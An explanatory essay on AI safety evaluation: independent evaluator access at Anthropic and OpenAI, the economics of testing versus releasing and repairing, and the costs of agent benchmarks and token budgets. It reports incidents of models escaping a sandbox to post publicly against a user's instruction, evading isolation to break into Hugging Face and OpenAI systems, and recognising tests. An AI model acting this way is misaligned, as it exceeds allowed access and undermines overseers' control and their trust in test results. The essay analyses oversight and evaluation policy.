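Outside testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a model where they used to get weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach the usage cap. Chan regards these limits, and the expense of the tests, as "downstream" of the fact that companies give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. An evaluator that complains publicly about its treatment may not get access to the next model.

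This view explains the short windows and usage caps well, because a developer could lift them at little expense, but it explains the cost of tests less well. A developer with a duty to support outside testing might have to supply the computing power, but it couldn't lower the market price of unpublished software flaws. One AI company responded to Canal by saying that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet.

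Since October 2026, two developers have given some evaluators much more access than before. The terms of that access show what companies withhold when price is hardly an issue.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and decides what falls into them.

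These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the report alone, and Anthropic had the right to redact and the power to block the review entirely, though it did neither.

METR published its first results under closer access on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. The closer outsiders get to the important evidence, the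 more of it would be useful to a rival, so competition limits checking here regardless of a test's cost or duration.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors with separate subjects. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the means of controlling them, and will publish two reports (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under Apollo's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI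 has declined to confirm something.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes in unusual detail the conditions under which Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will judge how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. The pilot starts in early December and lasts six weeks. Transluce's staff can read the models' unedited reasoning and many records of past tests. They may ask for more access as they go, and will report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which Apollo considers a neglected source of danger. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will, however, receive the full findings.

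METR's role at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access, and OpenAI's general terms let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work.

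Critics doubt that these assessments are independent. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow access and that none can see the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

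Gyges (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Gyges wrote this in September, before the terms were public. The terms give Anthropic no veto, which answers part of the objection because METR can publish bad news. But Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, and a bank can't tell its examiners to leave. Anthropic has at least acknowledged this gap by promising a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

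### Tests that nobody knows how to design

Better access would not solve the problem that concerns Cotra. She writes that "there are no settled methods" for measuring the danger that AI systems might escape human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but a high score may mean only that training taught the model to do well on tests. Chan told Axios that models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them, so testers can't be sure how they would behave otherwise. Running such a test a thousand more times would measure the model's behaviour during tests more precisely, but would not show whether it behaves the same way outside them.

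Cotra also thinks it is premature to talk of verifying developers' safety claims, because most of them are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, proposing hypotheses about the risk, finding ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, scientists without a stake in faster development could join the debate, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Much of this depends on what a developer will let others see, as Anthropic's redactions showed six weeks after she wrote.

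Her argument is specific to loss of control. In biology, testers know how to run an uplift trial, and a developer that wants a larger one can pay for more participants. Even where no method exists, developers can fund research to find one, so today's lack of methods may partly reflect how little they spent on the problem before. But if there is still no method a few weeks before a launch, spending more won't produce a valid test in time.

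### Where price still matters

The argument so far covers only the direct cost of checks, but delaying a release also costs money. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $1.3 billion a week. Customers would keep using the existing models during a delay, so the company would lose only part of that revenue. If it lost 5%, a one-week delay would cost $65 million, almost 250 times the estimated value of METR's eleven weeks of labour. A company could therefore consider the investigation practically free and still refuse to delay a release for it.

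Anthropic's stated plans fit this pattern. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Hosting evaluators takes some desks and computing and means giving up some confidentiality, but slowing down alone would lose it customers. Embedded evaluators can also work while training continues, so they don't add a wait at the end. Companies do sometimes accept delay, as both companies did when they slowed training after the summer's incidents, but by then the danger was no longer hypothetical.

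Small developers can't absorb even the direct costs as easily as Anthropic can. For a start-up with $5 million in yearly revenue, the $2 million cybersecurity test would take 40% of that revenue. Many such companies build on larger firms' models and can rely partly on those firms' tests, though less so if they have retrained the model or connected it to new tools. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in remarks reported by EconoTimes that the software around a model can change what it can do, and that assessing the complete system remains expensive.

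Price also limits the outside evaluators who provide second opinions. OpenAI will pay for Transluce's computing but not its staff, and METR used free computing from Anthropic but funded its own salaries. Refusing payment from developers protects an evaluator's independence, but someone else then has to fund each additional investigator. Evaluators without free or subsidized computing have to pay for that too, and Axios found that larger tests are becoming too expensive for some to build.

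## The view that it is often better to release, watch and repair

A developer can also look for a model's faults after releasing it. Customers soon give a model tasks that no tester thought of. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, engineers can add a filter or go back to an older version within hours, and customers don't have to install anything. People who hold this view want developers to spend less on the last weeks of testing and more on monitoring and repair.

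OpenAI calls its version of this approach "iterative deployment", which means releasing a series of gradually stronger models and learning from each. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a statement that the company once expected artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most work) to arrive in a sudden jump. A company that expects a jump can only practise for it, and will treat even weak models with great caution. If progress is gradual, OpenAI argues, developers make the next model safe by learning from the current one.

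OpenAI's usual example of too much caution is GPT-2, a language model it at first withheld in 2019, when it published only a smaller version. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry about releasing it misplaced in retrospect, but says it led the company to iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out". The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes the company's account and argues that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative. Both sides favour releasing in steps but disagree about how cautious each step should be. Altman also writes that OpenAI doesn't intend iterative deployment to be its only safety strategy, and that it will start cautiously and relax its limits as evidence accumulates.

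### What real use reveals

The most detailed recent example comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). OpenAI gave some of its staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and they saw it do things the company's tests had not caught. On one task, it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted a result on a public website. Its user had told it to post only to an internal chat channel, though the task's instructions said to post publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

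OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. When engineers replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the remaining ones minor. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

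This is good evidence for watching a model in use, although it is OpenAI's own account. It is weaker evidence for early public release, because the users were employees and the company could withdraw the model from all of them at once.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that ordinary tests miss such behaviour because most cover too few situations, don't resemble real use and are recognisable as tests. Their alternative relies on earlier releases. They take recent conversations between users and an older model, replace the older model's replies with ones the new model writes, and count the failures. In trials with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted whether error rates would rise or fall 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

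Experience with one model can improve the checks on the next before anyone uses it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents replaying past conversations as a supplement to red-teaming and targeted tests. A company with many customers has more conversations to replay than a start-up does, so the benefit is largest for the developers that have already released the most.

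### When to stop looking for faults

Software engineers have studied the choice between testing and releasing since at least 1980, when Kazuhira Okumoto and Amrit Goel published what Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency*, describe as the first cost-benefit analysis of it. Suppose a program contains *a* faults and testing finds them at a rate *b*. Each costs *c*₁ to fix during testing and *c*₂ after release, and testing costs *c*₃ per unit of time. The cheapest time to release is then:

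*t* = ln(*a*·*b*·(*c*₂ − *c*₁) / *c*₃) / *b*

This formula has the same form as the testing-time formula in the discussion of competition, with the expected number of faults in place of the probability of one danger and *c*₂ − *c*₁ in place of *L*. But *c*₂ − *c*₁ covers only the extra cost of a late repair. Huang and Lyu, relying on Boehm's work, say that *c*₂ is usually about ten times *c*₁. If late repairs cost hardly more than early ones, as Menzies and colleagues found in newer projects, the cheapest choice may be to release at once.

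However, a developer doesn't know how many faults its program contains. In 1988, Siddhartha Dalal and Colin Mallows dealt with this by basing the decision on the faults found so far. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains their rule. Suppose another day of testing costs *f*, including the cost of delay, and finding a fault before release saves *c*. If *R* faults remain and testers find a fraction *μ* of them each day, they will find about *μR* faults in one more day, saving *μRc*. The developer stops testing when that saving falls to *f*, which happens when *R* = *f*/(*μc*). It estimates *R* from how quickly the rate of new discoveries is falling.

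The explanation includes a simulated project with 1,250 faults, in which finding a fault early saves a fifth of the cost of a day's testing. The rule stops testing on day 82, when testers have found 989 faults and 261 remain. At that point, testers would still find about five faults a day, but this would save only about as much as the day's testing costs. If finding each fault saved the cost of a full day, testing would continue until roughly day 160 and leave about 50 faults.

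Leaving 261 faults in a product makes sense if they are all similarly minor. The simple version of the rule gives every fault the same cost, so a developer can't use it to find out whether one of the 261 is far worse than the rest.

Even for ordinary faults, the first signal to release can come too early, because a week in which testers find few faults may just be luck. In *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, Nagaraju and Fiondella applied Okumoto and Goel's formula to the records of a project with 397 known faults, updating the estimate as testers found more. With illustrative prices, releasing at the first signal would have cost $2.32 million, 21% more than the best choice in hindsight. Waiting through another 41 updates would have brought the cost within 0.3% of the best.

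### Why cheap repair brings releases forward

A software company can write one patch and send it to a million customers for little more than it costs to send it to a thousand, whereas a carmaker has to repair every faulty car separately. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) show in *Sell First, Fix Later* that this gives a software company an incentive to release a product early, with more bugs, and fix it once it has more customers.

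Their study also concludes that a vendor with no competitors releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. In an earlier version from 2003, Arora and colleagues included a competitor, and the firm with the more valuable product released sooner than a monopolist would. Its product had more bugs at first, but customers could use it earlier and the firm spent more on patches.

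In the earlier testing example, by contrast, the developer stopped after 3.2 weeks, although 9.2 weeks would have been best for society. The results differ because Arora and colleagues count what customers gain by having the product sooner. The testing example leaves out that gain, and harm to people other than the developer largely determines its result. A company can therefore spend too long removing small annoyances from a model and too little time checking it for catastrophic dangers.

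The best theoretical support for the release-and-repair view depends on the developer continuing to test after launch. In the model in *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems*, a developer that does so can launch sooner and at lower total cost than one that stops testing at launch. The product has more undiscovered bugs at launch, but users experience fewer failures because testers find many of the bugs before users do.

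Hosting a product gives the developer more control over repairs but doesn't guarantee that it will make them. *Patching the Cloud* compares vendors that run software for their customers with vendors whose customers run it themselves. The hosting vendor pays a larger share of the cost of defects, yet it profits most by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller proportion of them. Most leading AI developers are in a similar position, since customers use their models over the internet.

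The testing-time formula shows how strong the incentive can be. The developer without a close rival stood to lose *L* = $500 million from an undetected danger. Suppose this loss builds up at $5 million a day and finding and repairing the fault takes 100 days. If better monitoring and hosting cut the time to 20 days, *L* falls to $100 million. With *k* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.2 as before, *k*·*p*·*L* is $10 million, the same as the cost of a week of testing. Their ratio is 1 and ln(1) = 0, so releasing immediately is the cheapest choice. The developer's total expected cost falls from $52 million to $20 million.

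What happens to everyone else depends on whether faster repair protects them too:

| Effect of faster repair | Loss to society from an undetected danger | Weeks of testing | Chance of an undetected danger | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faster repair | $10 billion | 3.2 | 4% | $400 million |
| Cuts everyone's loss to a fifth | $2 billion | 0 | 20% | $400 million |
| Cuts only the developer's loss to a fifth | $9.6 billion | 0 | 20% | $1.92 billion |

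If faster repair helps everyone equally, each danger does a fifth of the harm but five times as many get through, so society's expected loss doesn't change. Society saves the $32 million that the testing cost, but it could do much better by combining six weeks of testing with fast repair, which would cost $60 million in total and reduce the expected loss to $20 million. If faster repair protects only the developer, society's expected loss becomes almost five times as large.

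### Harm that repair can't reach

Repair can prevent further harm but can't always undo what has already happened. In one harmless case, OpenAI staff quickly withdrew a public post by the model that had escaped its sandbox, but other people had already seen the method in it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cited it. Withdrawing instructions for a weapon an hour after publication would be just as ineffective. A developer also can't compensate someone who has died. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites the 2024 suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had become dependent on an AI companion.

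OpenAI accepts that release and repair does not suit every risk. In its *Preparedness Framework*, the company says it does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

Developers also can't repair copies they don't control. With ordinary software, many people never install the patch. Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Windows in March 2017, yet two months later the WannaCry ransomware hit more than 200,000 unpatched computers in over 150 countries, as August, Dao and Kim recount. Most of those computers' owners would presumably have wanted the protection, whereas someone who uses a published model to write malware has good reason to keep the old version. It is therefore odd that OpenAI's favourite example is GPT-2, since OpenAI was deciding whether to publish that model's weights.

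Another difficulty is that someone other than the developer may bear the losses. *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* compares patching with making vendors pay for customers' losses, and finds that patching can benefit society when it is cheap for customers or for the vendor. Hosted AI models often meet that condition. But a patch may come too late for a victim who isn't a customer. Williams and Scurrell mention a finance employee who transferred $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues. The employer may never have bought anything from the company whose tool made the imitations.

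Finally, someone has to notice the fault and report it. A programmer whose code doesn't run will complain the same day, but a person who gets useful advice on growing a pathogen won't say anything. Williams and Scurrell cite counts of AI incidents rising from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They consider these severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to stay quiet and the law requires reports only of serious cases. They also cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small firms, monitored the AI systems they used.

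Rare failures are even harder to detect. According to *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software*, testing typically finds only a small fraction of a program's errors, and the remaining errors are individually unlikely to cause trouble but significant together. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that OpenAI's replay method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The method would miss a failure that occurs once in a million messages, but that failure would happen a thousand times a day on a service that handles a billion messages a day. Being able to repair a model quickly is little help if the failure goes unnoticed for months.

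### Harm before release

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He thinks an intelligent, misaligned model will do damage earlier, during training or internal tests.

The Hugging Face break-in supports him. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company was running the models with reduced safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. They got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Moving money from pre-release checks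 to post-release monitoring would not have prevented any of these incidents, and might have made them more likely.

His claim is too broad if it includes misuse. Criminals can't use an unreleased model without stealing it or gaining access to the developer's systems, so public release still matters a great deal for that risk. It matters much less for the risk of a model acting against its developer's wishes, because that risk begins when the model can take actions on a computer.

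OpenAI has moved in Hobbhahn's direction since the summer. On 18 August, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was delaying its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Its framework requires safeguards during development at that level, whether or not it plans to release the model. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

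OpenAI's latest overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, divides safeguards among research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), the company trains models in environments without internet access and automatically stops work if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. It can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That would have been fast enough to stop the model that took an hour to leave its sandbox, if a person or a monitor had noticed what it was doing during that hour.

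OpenAI still learns from use and fixes the problems it finds, but it now starts well before the public has access. This answers part of Hobbhahn's objection. It also means that some checks a developer might have hoped to postpone until after release have to happen before internal use, or even before the next stage of training.

### Which faults can wait

Developers can leave a fault to repair after release if its effects are mild, users will report it soon, and every copy in use can be changed. Examples include a model refusing harmless questions about medicine or making mistakes in a popular programming language. Customers will find these faults faster than testers can, and delaying a launch to look for more of them may harm customers more than it helps them.

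A limited release may be a good way to find more serious faults, if they are common enough to appear in it. Suppose that 1,000 employees each use a model ten times a day. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses will turn up about once a day. On a public service with 100 million daily uses, it would turn up about 10,000 times a day, so the limited release reveals it with far less harm. But a fault that occurs once in 100 million uses would take the employees about 27 years to find, while the public would meet it on the first day. If a fault that rare could be disastrous, testers have to try to provoke it before release.

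Neither testing before release nor repairing afterward works well for emotional dependence on a chatbot. Dependence develops over months of conversation, and Williams and Scurrell argue that fixed tests before release can't detect it even in principle. Developers have to study it after release, but they can't rely on complaints, because dependent users may be the least likely to make them. They would have to follow users over time, and any repair would come too late for some of those users.

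Whether a fault can wait until after release also depends on the harm it could allow. If users find a way around a filter that blocks swearing, the developer can fix it the next morning. But the developer has to test a filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent before anyone outside the company can use the model, because a single answer may be all one user needs.

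## What thorough checking costs

Developers have to find the most harmful faults before release, but these are expensive to find because they are often rare or appear only when a model works on a hard task for hours. A single run of an automated test can cost less than $2, but a thorough check may take tens of thousands of runs, or runs that each last hundreds of times longer. A thorough check also requires experts to judge the results and a secure place to work.

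### What a test run costs

The fullest public accounts of testing costs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a university-led project that tests AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks. Kapoor and colleagues spent roughly $40,000 on 21,730 runs, an average of $1.84 each. In each run, one agent attempted one task from one of nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring) covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service.

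Prices vary enormously around that average. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists what it cost, as of April, to take one agent through a whole benchmark once:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that require web searches | $7.80 to $2,829 |
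| RE-Bench | Attempts seven AI research tasks, up to 8 hours each | $140 to $840 |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine learning competitions, 24 hours each | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicates 20 AI research papers | about $9,500 |

The MLE-Bench and PaperBench figures are based on OpenAI models from 2024, and the RE-Bench figure covers only chip rental. About $8,000 of the PaperBench total pays for the tested model's work, and $1,320 pays for a second model that grades it.

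Much of the range comes from the choice of model and of scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash. But a more expensive agent can do worse. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 and answered 28.5% of the questions correctly, while another cost $1,686 and answered 57.6% correctly. A tester who used only the first would have badly underestimated what agents could do.

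Repeating tests to check reliability multiplies all these costs. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent succeeded in 60% of single attempts, but its success rate fell to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight of eight attempts. Hugging Face estimates that running all of HAL's tests eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

A bill of that size matters little to a leading developer but a lot to outside testers. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), running one agent on eight of HAL's benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800, so a university can afford to check a few agents but not every new one. By October 2026, HAL had recorded 29,923 runs of 54 models, but only nine of those models had results on every benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes the many missing combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark to cost.

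These prices are also for fairly short tasks. HAL's runs used about 2.5 billion tokens in total, or roughly 115,000 each. A model trying to break into a company's network may need hundreds of times as many per run.

### Letting a model keep trying

In March 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets on a set of hacking tasks. At AISI, each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when models could use more than 10 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, testers would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

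*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended AISI's work in June to software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, each made ten attempts at each of 398 tasks from five benchmarks, almost 24,000 attempts in all. In half of the attempts, the testers' software reported to the model after each answer whether it was right, or how many points it had earned. In the other half, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer.

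A model could submit up to 999 answers within one attempt. When the record of its work grew too long, it wrote a summary and continued from that. The attempt ended when the model received confirmation of a correct answer, kept repeating itself or ran out of tokens. The study also uses AISI's earlier data from two hacking tests, which brings the totals to twelve models and seven benchmarks.

For the five main benchmarks, the researchers compared scores at the largest budget that testers typically use with scores at their own, higher limit:

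| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Raised to | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

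The gains in the first two rows varied widely from model to model, and the FrontierMath result is based on only twelve problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because scores started high. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of the research, compares 1 million tokens with 10 million on the same two benchmarks and finds an improvement of about 25%. On the hacking tests, most of the models were still improving when they reached the limit.

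HealthBench is different, because a model answering a medical question has no way to check its work and gains little by thinking for longer. Dividing the tokens among ten short attempts and counting only the best helped much more, raising the average score from 0.50 to 0.78. But this gain depends on someone recognising the best answer, which a novice asking for medical advice, or for help with a pathogen, may be unable to do.

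A hacker can tell whether an attempt succeeded, because a break-in either works or fails. On Humanity's Last Exam, further tries after the first answer raised the model's score by 25 points when it was told whether it was right, and by 9 points when it wasn't told. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where something outside the model can verify the answer, as when a programmer runs the code. A budget that is ample for testing a model's medical advice may therefore be far too small for testing its hacking ability.

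Testing on a small budget may also understate models' ability to attack more than their ability to defend. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that models solved more of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark with a larger budget. Extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work. The comparison covers only one benchmark of each kind, so the pattern may not hold for defensive work in general.

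### Why a cap hides the longest tasks

A model's "80% time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI estimates that, on its hacking tasks, the time horizon of the best recent models rises from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed at each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. This number rose roughly as the time a person needs for the task, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. At a power of 1, a task that takes a person twice as long takes a model twice as many tokens. A one-minute task takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions.

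A model capped at 2.5 million tokens gets a full attempt at the short tasks but runs out partway through many of the long ones. Testers then see success fall as the tasks lengthen, just as they would if the model weren't good enough. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester with a 10-million-token cap would have recorded only failures, even for models that could complete it with more tokens.

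The 14-hour figure is less certain than the finding that caps matter. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May 2026 the longest task in the set took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. The best models scored almost perfectly on those six. The 14-hour estimate therefore depends more on a trend line than on tasks of that length.

AISI has kept the 2.5-million-token cap for tracking progress because a constant limit lets it compare new models with old ones. But newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the cap understates their improvement. Among models released over the past year, the time horizon has grown about 60% more steeply at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A low cap is even more misleading when a developer wants to rule out a dangerous ability, because a determined attacker won't keep to it.

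Readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's ability or the token cap. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 published sources of benchmark results gave no token budget.

### What a bigger budget would cost

Long runs are cheaper than their token counts suggest. In March, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 96 tasks in its full set of short hacking tests would cost about $4,800. By July, a 100-million-token run of "The Last Ones" cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, or $850 for the ten runs that AISI gives each model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a cost of $1.19 a run for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though that model got less far through the attack.

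At these prices, the cost of computing hardly explains why a rich developer would set a 2.5-million-token cap. But there may be no budget large enough to show the most a model can do. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

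AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% on simulated network attacks when the token budget rose from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off. If performance is still rising when the money for testing runs out, testers know only that the model can do at least that well.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by "cost per success", the price of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high at first because few attempts succeed with a small budget. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point shows what an attack would cost a criminal who wanted to keep spending down. A government trying to break into a particular network might spend far more, so a developer that stopped testing there could miss what the model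 would do for its most dangerous users.

Testers have to choose between very long tasks and a wide variety of tasks. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave each of four agents five attempts at each problem, with 100 million tokens per attempt. The researchers limited the experiment to fourteen problems because of their computing budget, but the full design still called for 28 billion tokens, which would cost about $24,000 at AISI's price for Opus 4.6.

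A week-long task could need a billion tokens or more, which would cost at least $850 per attempt at the same price. Ten attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost $850,000. A leading developer could still afford this, but most people who might want to check its results could not.

The price of a given level of AI ability falls quickly, which helps both testers and attackers. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimates that it falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. A task that costs $10,000 with AI today might therefore cost between $11 and $1,100 in a year. Cottier estimated in May 2025 that thorough and timely evaluation would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. The argument for spending this much is that an attack only a government can afford this year may soon be within a teenager's means. If a model's weights are public, a test that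 leaves out attacks because few people can afford them may be out of date within months.

### How a small budget delays the warning

Budgets also affect when testers notice that a model has crossed a capability threshold. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates this with models that improve from 2025 to 2030. The length of task they can complete doubles about every seven months, the trend METR had measured. Every three months, a tester assembles a new set of tasks, ideally ranging from those the current model completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time.

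In METR's data, the cost of running a task roughly doubled when the time a person needed for it doubled. Let *x* be the number of doublings, so that a task costs 2^*x*. If the tester spreads the tasks evenly from an easy level *b* to a hard level *u*, the total cost is proportional to 2^*u* − 2^*b*. A tester who has only a fraction *f* of that money, and drops the hardest tasks first, must stop at:

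*u*′ = log₂(2^*b* + *f*·(2^*u* − 2^*b*))

Suppose the easiest task takes a person one minute and the hardest takes 256 minutes, a range of eight doublings. With half the money needed to run every task, the tester loses only those longer than about 128 minutes, which is one eighth of the set. With a tenth of the money, the tester can still afford more than half of the tasks, but none longer than about 27 minutes. Long tasks are tempting to cut because dropping a few saves a lot of money, but they are also the tasks on which a newly dangerous model would first stand out.

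Bova compares two ways of turning results into a warning. One adds up the success rates, weighting harder tasks more, and triggers a warning when the total passes a set score. If the hardest tasks are missing, a model can pass all the others and still fall short of that score. The simulated tester then gives the warning late, and sometimes never within the simulated period. The danger threshold in these simulations is the ability to do tasks that take a person about twelve days.

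The other is METR's method, which fits a curve to how success falls as tasks get longer and uses it to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With this method, the simulated tester detected the crossing on time even after large budget cuts. Results from shorter tasks still help fit the curve, so losing the longest tasks harms the estimate less.

However, the simulation favours this method, because Bova generates the models' results from the same kind of curve that the method fits. Bova also gives every curve the same steepness, although steepness varied considerably among real models. AISI's experience in May points to another limit. If a model passes nearly all the longest tasks, testers have no falling part of the curve to fit.

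A low token cap could also be worse for METR's method than leaving tasks out. When a model fails a task because it ran out of tokens, the failure counts as evidence of weakness and pulls the whole curve towards shorter tasks, while a dropped task adds no data. AISI's estimates of 2 and 14 hours show how large that error can be. A tester short of money might learn more by giving a model enough tokens on a few tasks than by giving it too few on many.

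### Showing that a failure is rare

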